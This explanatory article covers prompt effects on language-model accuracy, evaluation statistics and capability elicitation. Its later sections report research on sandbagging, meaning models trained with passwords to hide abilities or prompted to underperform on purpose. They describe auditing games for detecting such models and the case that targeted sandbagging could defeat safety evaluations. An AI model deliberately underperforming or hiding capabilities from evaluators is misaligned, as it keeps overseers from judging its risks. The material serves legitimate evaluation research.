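The reasoning version of each Qwen3 model has the same weights, with thinking mode switched on. Qwen3-14B did slightly better with the single word "Wait" added than with thinking mode. "Wait" contains no method and no information about where the error is, so the corrections must have come from the model's weights.

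"Wait" isn't completely neutral, though. People usually write it when something is wrong, and every one of Tsui's cases contained an error. Part of the gain could therefore come from the model becoming more likely to abandon any answer, right or wrong. Tsui could have checked this by also adding "Wait" after correct solutions.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical example in the ordinary instruction datasets contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while the typical example in two large datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of such reasoning reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the examples came from subjects other than maths, yet the model got better at correcting maths errors, so it had probably picked up a habit of checking rather than more arithmetic.

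### A switch inside the model

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Tsui recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of each error, once with the error in the user's message and once with it in the model's own reply. The average difference between the two is a direction in the space of possible activity, pointing from the user's message to the model's reply.

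Tsui then subtracted this direction from the model's activity while it processed an error in its own reply. The prompt stayed the same, but the model corrected itself more often, and the effect grew as the subtraction increased from one to three times the original difference. Subtracting a random direction of the same size generally had little effect. A direction computed from the GSM8K errors also worked on the other datasets, except that Qwen2.5-7B's blind spot on the trivial questions was too small for a clear test. At five times the original difference, however, Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions dropped from 48.6% to 27.3%.

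This is stronger evidence than a change of wording can provide, because it shows that altering the model's internal activity is enough to start a correction. But it doesn't explain why adding "Wait" works. The word moved Llama's activity in the relevant direction by only 9% of the original difference, and Qwen's by 1%, so it apparently works in some other way. Tsui suggests that the models learned from ordinary text that a re-evaluation tends to follow such words, but hasn't tested this.

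### Errors that models really make

Inserted errors make the comparison fair, but they aren't typical of a model's mistakes. No current model would write that 1 + 1 is 3, for example. Tsui therefore also collected errors that models had made themselves and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors.

So for at least 4 to 11% of these natural errors, the model could have noticed the mistake but didn't. The rest could be errors it couldn't recognise or errors it could have recognised with a better prompt. The share is far below 64.5%, as expected, since a model tends to make errors on problems that are hard for it. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even for inserted errors, so a model that already reasons has less to gain from an added "Wait".

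### Changing course on purpose

Reasoning models sometimes write "Wait" on their own and then try something else. Developers have presented such passages as moments of insight. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) checked whether these changes lead to better answers. They trained small models on maths, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a crowded grid, and analysed more than a million passages of written reasoning. They counted a passage only if it contained both a phrase such as "wait" and a real change of plan.

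About 6.3% of the passages changed course, and those mostly ended in worse answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 14.4% of the time when it changed course and 32.7% when it didn't. Part of that gap exists because models change course more often on hard problems. After the researchers adjusted for differences between problems, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm, because a model may change course when an attempt is already failing. On crosswords, accuracy was higher when models changed course, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the same adjustment.

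D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro then prompted the model to reconsider. After it had answered each problem normally, they had it answer again with the added cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Across all attempts on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. They report that the gains were larger when the model had been uncertain the first time, which they judged by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens.

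The cue combines "Wait" with a version of the step-by-step phrase, so it isn't clear which part helped. It added only 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour, where the model had solved almost nothing without it. Reconsidering can't help much if the model can't produce a better answer.

The maths results also show what happens to correct answers, which Tsui's benchmark couldn't show. The second attempt turned 50,574 of about 217,000 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 of about 103,000 right answers into wrong ones, roughly 23% of each group. Accuracy rose because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. With the same switching rates, the cue would lower the accuracy of a model that was right 90% of the time to about 72%. A more reliable model would presumably change fewer of its correct answers, but the calculation shows why it makes sense to ask for a second attempt only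 when the model seems uncertain.

### What a text prompt can't do

These experiments show how much a few words can change, but some limits remain whatever the wording. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive several of these limits mathematically in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. A hard prompt is made of ordinary tokens rather than numbers inserted directly into the model.

The theorems assume that the model's weights stay fixed and that the same prompt comes before every question in the task. A prompt succeeds if the model then gives the desired answers a high enough probability, which is stricter than requiring a correct final result. Most of the limits concern very long answers or prompts, and the theorems don't give a practical length at which these limits take effect.

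The simplest limit comes from counting. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are about a million prompts of one or two words, but 10^15 possible five-word answers. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, these prompts can produce at most about a million of those answers for any one question. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result for models that choose their words with some randomness.

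They also show that a short prompt has little effect on the probability of a long answer. For an answer y with n tokens, the average loss is

loss = −ln(probability of y) / (n + 1),

where a lower loss means that the model finds the answer more likely. If prompts grow more slowly than answers, for example in proportion to the square root of the answer's length, then for long enough answers the loss is almost the same with and without the prompt. The reason is much like the dilution that Xiang measured. The prompt may strongly affect the first words of the answer, but it has less and less influence on later ones.

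The theorem is about how likely each word of one fixed answer is, given the correct words before it, so it doesn't contradict the large gains from "Let's think step by step" or "Wait". In practice, a short prompt can change how the reply begins, and the whole reply can then turn out completely different because the model builds on what it has already written, as it did when it kept writing in the language it had started in.

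Making the prompt much longer eventually causes the opposite problem, where the question hardly affects the answer. Yu and colleagues prove that if a prompt is far longer than the answer, an answer it makes likely for one question becomes almost as likely for any other question with the same length and last token. They use this effect to show that, for some sets of questions, no fixed model can be prompted into every possible set of answers. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, but the proof covers only specially constructed models.

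A one-line reminder is too short to contain a long program, so if a model writes a secure backend after a generic reminder about security, most of what makes the backend secure must come from the weights. This counting argument doesn't work for short answers such as "125" or "drive", because a prompt can easily contain the answer or a hint that gives it away.

Yu and colleagues also prove that the best prompt is hard to find. Given a model, a task and a limit on length, deciding whether any prompt works well enough is NP-complete, even when the task is a single question. Nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem. This result describes the worst case, and people do find useful prompts. But an evaluator who tries hundreds of wordings without success may still have missed one that works.

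## How can a real gain be told from noise?

An evaluator who tries many wordings may pick one that only seems to work. Many of the gains reported for short additions to a prompt, such as the closing sentence in Mittal's study of forgotten formatting rules, are only a few points. Chance can easily produce differences of that size on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

### A five-point gain on 198 questions

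Suppose a model answers 60% of 198 questions correctly. With a different 198 questions of the same kind, it would probably have scored a little higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance differences. For a share p of n questions, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/198) = 0.035,

or about 3.5 points. Now suppose the model scores 65% with a reminder. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 4.9 points. A reminder with no effect would then produce a gap of 5 points or more, in one direction or the other, about three times in ten. By the usual standard, the gap would have to be nearly 10 points to count as evidence.

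Evaluators can do better than this because they normally give the model the same questions with both prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the results question by question, which removes the differences in question difficulty that affect both scores. Suppose the reminder fixes 14 wrong answers, breaks 8 right ones and leaves the other 176 unchanged. The gain is 6 questions, or 3 points, with a standard error of only about 2.4 points.

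McNemar's test uses just the 22 questions whose result changed. If the reminder did nothing, a change would be as likely to break an answer as to fix one, so the 22 changes would behave like 22 tosses of a coin. The test calculates

(14 − 8)²/(14 + 8) = 1.64,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.20. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the reminder has no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. This formula is an approximation. Working out the coin tosses exactly gives 0.29, which is more reliable with so few changes. Either way, the evidence for the reminder is weak.

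The same gain can be much stronger evidence if the reminder breaks fewer answers. A reminder that fixed six answers and broke none would also gain 3 points, but its exact p-value would be 0.03.

A bigger test would also help. If the reminder's true effect is 3 points and it changes the same share of answers, an evaluator needs about 940 questions for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05.

### Asking each question more than once

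A model can also give different answers to the same question, which adds a second kind of noise. If it answers each of n questions K times, the variance of its average score (the square of the standard error) is

variance = (Q + A/K)/n.

Q measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and A measures how much its results vary on a single question. Repeating the questions reduces only the variance that comes from A. In an example Miller gives, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which makes A twice Q. Asking each question four times instead of once then halves the total variance, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it.

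Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models are compared on the same questions, variation between a model's answers to the same question typically adds more noise than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant, if the evaluator takes one answer per problem and compares only the overall scores. Comparing the results problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang compared different models, but the same method works for one model with two prompts. It should work even better there, because the same questions tend to be hard for a model with either prompt.

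However, repeated answers are not a substitute for more questions. An evaluator who treats a hundred answers to each of 198 questions as 19,800 independent results will get a standard error that is far too small. Questions that share material cause a similar problem. Many questions in the reading benchmark DROP are about the same passage, and when Miller accounted for this, the standard error tripled.

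### "Please" and "I order you"

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini every question in GPQA Diamond 100 times with each of four prompts. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question."

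The choice between these two openings could have a large effect on single questions. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between them on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. With 100 answers per prompt, the standard error of such a difference is at most about 7 points, so differences this large aren't noise, even if they are the most extreme among 198 questions.

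Over the whole benchmark, these swings largely cancelled out. The share of questions answered correctly most of the time was 4.0 percentage points higher for GPT-4o when the prompt gave an order, and 6.6 points higher for GPT-4o-mini when it asked politely. The first difference wasn't significant. The second had a p-value of 0.006, but it was one of 36 comparisons in the report and would not be significant after correcting for that many. Someone who tried the two openings on only one question could have seen a large difference and drawn useless advice from it.

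The fourth prompt in the experiment left out an instruction about how to format the answer. The effect of this omission depended on how many of the 100 answers to a question had to be correct for the question to count as passed. The table shows how many more points the models scored with the formatting instruction than without it.

| Correct answers needed, out of 100 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
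| All 100 | +8.6 | +12.1 |
| At least 90 | +5.6 | +10.1 |
| At least 51 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

The instruction made the models more consistent on questions they usually got right, but it didn't increase the number of such questions. It therefore raised scores a great deal when a model had to answer a question correctly on every attempt, but not when a majority of attempts was enough. Some of the inconsistency may come from grading, because a single answer in an unexpected format is enough to fail the stricter standard.

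Meincke and colleagues also report that neither model was significantly better than random guessing when all 100 answers to a question had to be correct. They compared the models with a pass rate of 25%, which is too harsh because someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get the same question right 100 times in a row.

### Tips, threats and expert roles

Two later reports in the series tested prompt additions unrelated to the task. The third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tried offering models a tip and threatening them. According to Wharton Generative AI Labs' *Research and Insights*, neither significantly improved performance on challenging benchmarks. Results on individual questions again varied dramatically, with no reliable way to predict which questions would benefit.

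The fourth report, *Playing Pretend*, tested roles such as "You are a world-class physics expert". According to Knowledge at Wharton, the researchers gave six models nearly 200 PhD-level questions from one test and 300 similarly hard ones from another. Each model answered each question 25 times with each prompt. Expert roles brought no consistent improvement, even when the role matched the subject. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* names Gemini 2.0 Flash as a notable exception.

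Telling the model to answer as a toddler did lower accuracy in four of the six models, so the experiment could detect a change. When given an expert role from the wrong field, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes refused to answer because it supposedly lacked the expertise. On some questions it refused more than 10 times in 25 attempts. These refusals lower the score but don't measure what the model knows.

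Additions like these are a useful comparison for reminders. If a note about units raises a score by 3 points and the offer of a tip does the same, the gain probably had nothing to do with units.

### When a result disappears, and when it is really zero

*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) describes a large effect that was only noise. Ku gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test with three prompts: a plain question, one that added an expert role and a step-by-step method, and one that asked for only the letter of the answer. On a 77-question test, a model with 8 billion parameters scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with these prompts, respectively (p = 0.010 for the differences). On 1,037 other questions, the same model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, and the apparent benefit of asking for only a letter disappeared.

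Because Ku tested eight models, a p-value of 0.010 for one of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the prompts made no difference to any model, there was about an 8% chance that at least one would produce a result this extreme.

A difference that isn't significant may still be real, because a small or noisy test can miss it. To show that a prompt has practically no effect, a researcher needs an equivalence test, which means deciding how large a difference would matter and then checking whether the data rule out anything larger. Ku set this threshold at 2 points. On the larger set, all nine comparisons for GPT-5 and all nine for Claude Opus 4 passed, but both models already scored about 98%, so they had almost no room to gain. None of the comparisons for the two small models passed, so their results are compatible with no effect but also with one of more than 2 points.

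### How sensitive are models to wording?

Prompt sensitivity is the variation in a model's score caused by changes in wording or format that shouldn't matter. It became a serious concern after *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of changing only details such as colons, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, but with Llama-2-13B the gap reached as much as 76 points.

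In one task, a model sorted passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would have scored about 25%, so ignorance of the answers can't alone explain the 4.3%. The model may have strongly favoured a category that was rarely correct, in which case the colons caused a default shift.

The scoring method also affected how sensitive the models seemed to formatting. When Sclar and colleagues required the reply to begin with exactly the expected answer, 24% of single format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they instead scored the valid option to which the model assigned the highest probability, 11% did.

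Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from scoring. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks. For the multiple-choice questions, they first compared the probabilities a model assigned to the listed options. They then let the model write its answer and had another language model judge whether it was correct. On a science benchmark, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates was 28 points with the first method and 0.5 with the second.

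This comparison changes two things at once, because the model also writes out an answer in the second method. The results on MATH avoid this problem, because there the model wrote out its answer in both cases. The ordinary grading program could also match equivalent formulas that were written differently. The templates made little difference whether the program or the language model did the grading, so a good grading program seems to be enough, at least for maths.

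Individual answers still changed. People who checked a sample of the answers found that 27% of the questions had both right and wrong answers across the 12 templates. The average can stay almost constant while this happens, as it did with "Please" and "I order you".

Vague prompts also add noise. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts, which barely describe the task, with ten that state the task and the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3% across the clear ones. Average accuracy was just 3% higher with the clear prompts, and on one news classification task it was lower. An evaluator who adds a reminder to a vague prompt may therefore see a large gain merely because the reminder clarifies the task.

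Newer and larger models still have the problem to some degree. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The table shows the average drop in accuracy from the most harmful change of each kind.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar changes | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 points | 0.4 points |
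| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 points | 0.9 points |

These figures are based on the worst change in each group, so they overstate the effect of a typical change. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so some of the variation they attribute to the prompts is ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt. But the typos clearly did harm, and letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason in writing changed the damage only slightly.

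Paraphrases matter more than typos when evaluating reminders, because evaluators normally spell the prompt correctly but have to choose among many ways to phrase it. Rewording had little effect on average performance for two of these three models. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, it could lower performance by as much as many reminders raise it.

### What a convincing test needs

Each part of a good design protects against a particular mistake.

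| Part of the design | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Several wordings of the reminder and the plain prompt | Crediting the reminder with the luck of one phrasing |
| A neutral addition of equal length | Crediting its content with an effect that any extra text would have |
| Several answers to each question | Taking variation between answers for an effect |
| A count of answers broken as well as fixed | Missing the harm behind a small average gain |
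| A correction for the number of comparisons | Reporting the luckiest of many results |
| A plan fixed in advance | Choosing the measure or subset that flatters the reminder |

The evaluator should average the results over the wordings, not report the best one. *From Canonical to Complex (2025)* tested 17 prompts on undergraduate thermodynamics questions, running each three times. Average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% across the prompts, while chance variation in a three-run average was about 3 points. With 17 prompts, that much variation would by itself put roughly 10 points between the best and the worst. The observed gap of 18 points still suggests that the prompts differed, but the evidence is much weaker than a comparison of 18 with 3 would imply.

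Different wordings of one question don't count as separate questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. It also includes a null test that compares two sets of answers from the same model, where finding a difference means the analysis is faulty.

When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grader adds further uncertainty. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary standard errors in two such applications were 53 to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of grader and the wording of its prompt.

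For the plank problem, the neutral addition could be "Note that the carpenter is working on a Tuesday." An irrelevant remark like this might distract the model, which would make the reminder look good by comparison. The reminder should therefore beat both the neutral addition and the plain prompt.

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) applied this double requirement to small programming models retrying tasks they had failed. The models passed the visible tests on 10 of 40 tasks when given information about their errors, and on 12 when given a placebo that kept the form of the prompt but removed the useful content. So the study provides no evidence that the information helped, although 40 tasks are too few to show that it was useless.

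Equal length can refer to the prompt or to the reply. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) replaced worked examples with random text of the same length. For Llama 3.3 70B, the random text accounted for 79% of the change that the examples had caused in the model's internal activity. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, but it shows how much of an apparent effect can come from something other than the content.

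*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)* controls for reply length by comparing a prompt that asks for academic citations with one that asks for an answer of similar length but doesn't mention citations or sources. A reminder that leads to longer replies needs the same kind of control, for the same reason that the choice of baseline matters in tests of "Let's think step by step".

If an evaluator tests 20 useless reminders independently, the chance that at least one reaches a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Holm's method is an easy way to correct for this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge (2026)* used it for seven comparisons between features of grading prompts. With seven comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, to count as significant, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails.

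The correction works only if the evaluator counts every comparison, including those that showed no gain, and a plan written beforehand makes that possible. The plan should specify the wordings, the questions, the number of answers, the scoring rule and the main comparison. It should also specify how large an effect would matter, so that a null result can be informative. If the evaluator first searches for a good wording, the final test needs new questions. If a reminder could simply push the model towards one answer, the plan should include paired scoring, because a default shift can pass every statistical test in the table.

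## How much capability do prompts leave unmeasured?

A careful test can show that a reminder raised a model's score, but not how much further the score could rise. Unless the model guessed or recited its answers, the score is a lower bound on its ability. The score is an estimate of that ability only if the evaluator has good reason to think that further attempts to raise it would add little.

Failure across many prompts is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), count a model as having a capability if it shows it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For translating French words, a request to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that includes a French dictionary isn't. They point out that this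 definition makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability, since the right prompt may exist and, as Yu and colleagues proved, be extremely hard to find.

Benchmark averages can also understate what a model can do at its best. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that an agent may fail because of a refusal, a broken server or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors), none of which has much to do with the ability being tested. A person can clear such obstacles in a few long trials, but not across hundreds of tasks.

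### Hiding an ability on purpose

The simplest way to judge an elicitation method is to try it on a model whose real ability is known. Such models rarely occur naturally, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained some to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The password gives no information about how to do the task, so the score with the password measures the model's real ability.

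They then tried to restore that performance without the password. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and the main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering MMLU questions. Solved examples in the prompt didn't help, and guesses at the password helped only when they were very close to it.

Fine-tuning worked far better. On tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a model can learn much less from a one-letter answer than from a whole program. Fine-tuning on one area of maths also restored performance in the others, usually even when each area had its own password.

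The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below their own scores with the password. This is a problem for testing abilities beyond what people can demonstrate. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers it produces itself. This recovered most of the coding ability if the locked model's answers without the password were good enough to start from. It did worse on maths, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

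Greenblatt and colleagues give three reasons why natural failures may be harder to fix:

- A locked model can follow a simple rule about the password, while a natural failure may depend on the context in more complicated ways.
- The locked models at least attempted the task, which gave reinforcement learning something to work with. A natural model might never try the approach that would succeed.
- The researchers had trained the strong behaviour directly, so it may have been closer to the surface than a natural hidden ability would be.

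Researchers checked part of this with very small models on an artificial task. Models that had the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned the rule later. Even so, the number of examples was small, and all the models eventually recovered.

### Comparing elicitation methods

Hofstätter and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). They built ordinary password-locked models and more resistant ones that used circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal signals. Fine-tuning worked best overall. On multiple-choice questions, solved examples and prefilled replies, in which the evaluator writes the model's opening words, worked reasonably well. Steering the model's internal activity didn't work. On programming tasks, only further training recovered the hidden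 ability of the more resistant models.

This ranking doesn't always hold. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test, in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. In one experiment, they prompted models to give wrong answers and then tried to restore their accuracy on MMLU.

| Method | Mistral 24B | Qwen3 32B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.3 70B |
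|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 27.3% | 47.3% | 16.5% |
| Prefilled reply | 30.8% | 67.8% | 42.3% | 27.8% |
| Five solved examples | 15.6% | 73.0% | 51.3% | 20.0% |
| Random noise added to the weights | 33.0% | 56.5% | 45.9% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 64.9% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning was the best of these methods for three models, but for Qwen3, prompting with five solved examples scored 16 points higher. The same examples lowered Mistral's score to 15.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so unless many replies were unreadable, Mistral must have been able to tell some right answers from wrong ones to score this low.

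Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked Mistral models built with Hofstätter and colleagues' methods. Prompting clearly worked better than fine-tuning on these models. Solved examples brought them to 57.8% and 51.4%, and a prefilled reply did almost as well. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights brought them to 39.2% and 21.5%, and fine-tuning all the weights did worse.

The study doesn't explain the reversal, but one likely cause is too few training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions, while at least some of the fine-tuning in the newer study used only sixteen. The results also varied widely between runs. An evaluator who relies on a single method, even fine-tuning, can therefore miss much of what a model can do.

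### When nobody knows which models are holding back

In these experiments, the researchers knew that the models were hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the investigators did not know which models were hiding abilities. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password, and a second team had to identify those two. The second team had 160 person-hours to prompt the models, read transcripts and examine the models' internal signals, but classified only one model correctly.

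Prompting caused most of the mistakes. The team tried solved examples and sixteen other additions to the prompt, including Bible verses, expecting sandbagging models to improve much more than honest ones. But Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, improved less than some of the honest models, and irrelevant text sometimes raised honest models' scores as much as serious attempts did. A gain from a prompt was therefore weak evidence of whether a model had been holding back.

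Once the team had permission to train the models, it fine-tuned most of them, each time on one correct solution that a stronger model had written for a test task. This training made Cedar perform better than it had with its password. The team ran out of time to train Oak, the other sandbagging model, on the kind of task where it was holding back, but a later analysis found that one example of that kind of task would have restored its performance too.

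Fine-tuning also raised honest models' scores, by 10 points in two cases. On the task where Oak had been holding back, fine-tuning raised its score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. Fine-tuning must therefore have done more than remove the planted restriction. In tic-tac-toe, for instance, the computer opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win every game by copying the example. Most models reached nearly 100%, which is very weak evidence of hidden ability at the game.

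### What a better scaffold adds

Tools and repeated attempts can raise scores without any change to the weights. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. With the paper's simple scaffold, which provided two command-line tools and a file editor and set a limit of 50 messages, the model solved about 33% of the problems. With the best public scaffold known to use the same model, it solved 62.2%.

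The better scaffolds typically gave models more tools or more computation, and often included prompts for particular steps, such as locating the bug, writing a test and trying again. Some of the difference therefore comes from help with the method, not just better access to an existing ability. The 62.2% figure is also not an upper limit, since it was only the best published result. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, Pimpale and colleagues found a much smaller gap and suggested that people had put less effort into raising scores on it.

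Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled comparison. GAIA is a benchmark of assistant tasks that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions three times with each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools
- a division of work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer
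- a written plan, which the model then carries out from a fresh prompt

The table gives the difference in percentage points between each model's best and worst scaffold.

| Model | Level 1 (easier) | Level 2 (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and reviewer. This was the largest gap of any model, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. More structure didn't always help. On the easier questions, Haiku solved only 22.6% when it had to plan first, clearly fewer than with either of the other scaffolds.

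The 28-point gap for Opus may be too large. The table leaves out attempts interrupted by a software fault, most of which used the two more structured scaffolds. If all the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway, the gap would be 14 points. ReAct also had a different set of tools, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold's structure. The small gaps for GPT-5.5 may be due to chance, which alone would put a few points between the best and worst of three scores.

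Starace switched off reasoning mode in all the models to control costs and keep the comparison fair, so even the best scores could understate what the models can do.

### A memory that really is limited

A scaffold can also produce a behaviour that instructions fail to produce. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, reminders of human limits mostly failed, but a memory module with only four slots succeeded. A model read the material, wrote a short summary in each slot, and had to answer from those summaries alone.

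The study scored each model from 0 to 1 by how closely its spread of results matched that of 50 people. On digit recall, the four-slot memory raised one Qwen3 model's score by 0.61. On story retelling, the reminder did raise the same model's score, by 0.32, perhaps because a model can easily write a vaguer story on request.

GPT-5.4 also became more humanlike when the prompt included five people's answers to the same memory task, but not when it included their answers to a different one. The model probably learned from the examples roughly how much people remember in that task. If the examples had brought out a general ability to imitate human forgetting, answers to the different task should have helped too.

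Models with the four-slot memory had scores similar to people's but made somewhat different mistakes. When people recalled a string of digits incorrectly, they gave the right number of digits 55% of the time. Models that had only the reminder did so 87% of the time, typically changing a digit or two in the middle. Models with the four-slot memory often left off the end of the string.

### How hard do evaluators try?

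The size of the elicitation gap depends partly on how much effort evaluators make, which can vary between models. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its published results as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less for the others. This is reasonable when time is short, but it means that some of the difference between two models' scores may come from unequal tuning.

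A more basic problem is that many academic papers test weaker models than the best ones available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) looked at papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and compared the models in each paper with the strongest public model at the time of testing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The median gap was 10.45 points, which is larger than the 7.9-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

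Starace cites a slightly different figure from this audit, 10.85 points, and calls it an elicitation gap. But the figure measures the age and tier of the models, not how much better the same models could have done with more effort. It also depends on estimated dates, because most papers don't report when they ran their tests. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

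Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor examined in their audit, only 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on or off. Someone who reads that a model failed a task therefore often can't tell whether the evaluator had turned on reasoning, the model's most basic protection against careless mistakes.

### From a lower bound to an upper bound

A lower bound on capability is often not enough for safety decisions. A developer may need to know that a model won't exceed some level of dangerous performance once people are using it. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out the conditions under which a test would justify that claim.

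The simplest approach is to prompt a version of the model that its developer has trained to help with every request, including harmful ones. The argument for relying on this version's score assumes that the evaluators have listed the ways the model might underperform, such as sandbagging, reluctance to cause harm, or imitating how a human would respond. It also assumes that training the model to be helpful has removed most of these behaviours and that any that remain are unlikely.

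The last premise is the hardest to defend, because a model that sandbags only on the most important tests would rarely do so during ordinary training. Redwood suggests looking for three kinds of evidence against such targeted sandbagging: the model can't think of a sandbagging strategy, its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, and it shows no odd pattern of failing easy problems while solving hard ones. Redwood judged that the models of the time weren't capable of it. That judgment is less reassuring now, because Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use.

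If evaluators can't rule out sandbagging, they can fine-tune the model on some dangerous tasks and then test it on others. The argument for this method depends on different premises, any of which could be false.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A model that would underperform on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks | The model may hold back on only one task, which happens to be in the test set |
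| The training signal penalises underperformance | People's examples or judgements may fall short of the model's best work |
| Training removes the underperformance it penalises | There may be too few examples, or the model may never try the strategy that deserves a reward |

The second row can matter even for models that aren't superhuman overall. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants. Training such an agent to imitate a person could make it perform worse, because it would lose a strategy that suits it better.

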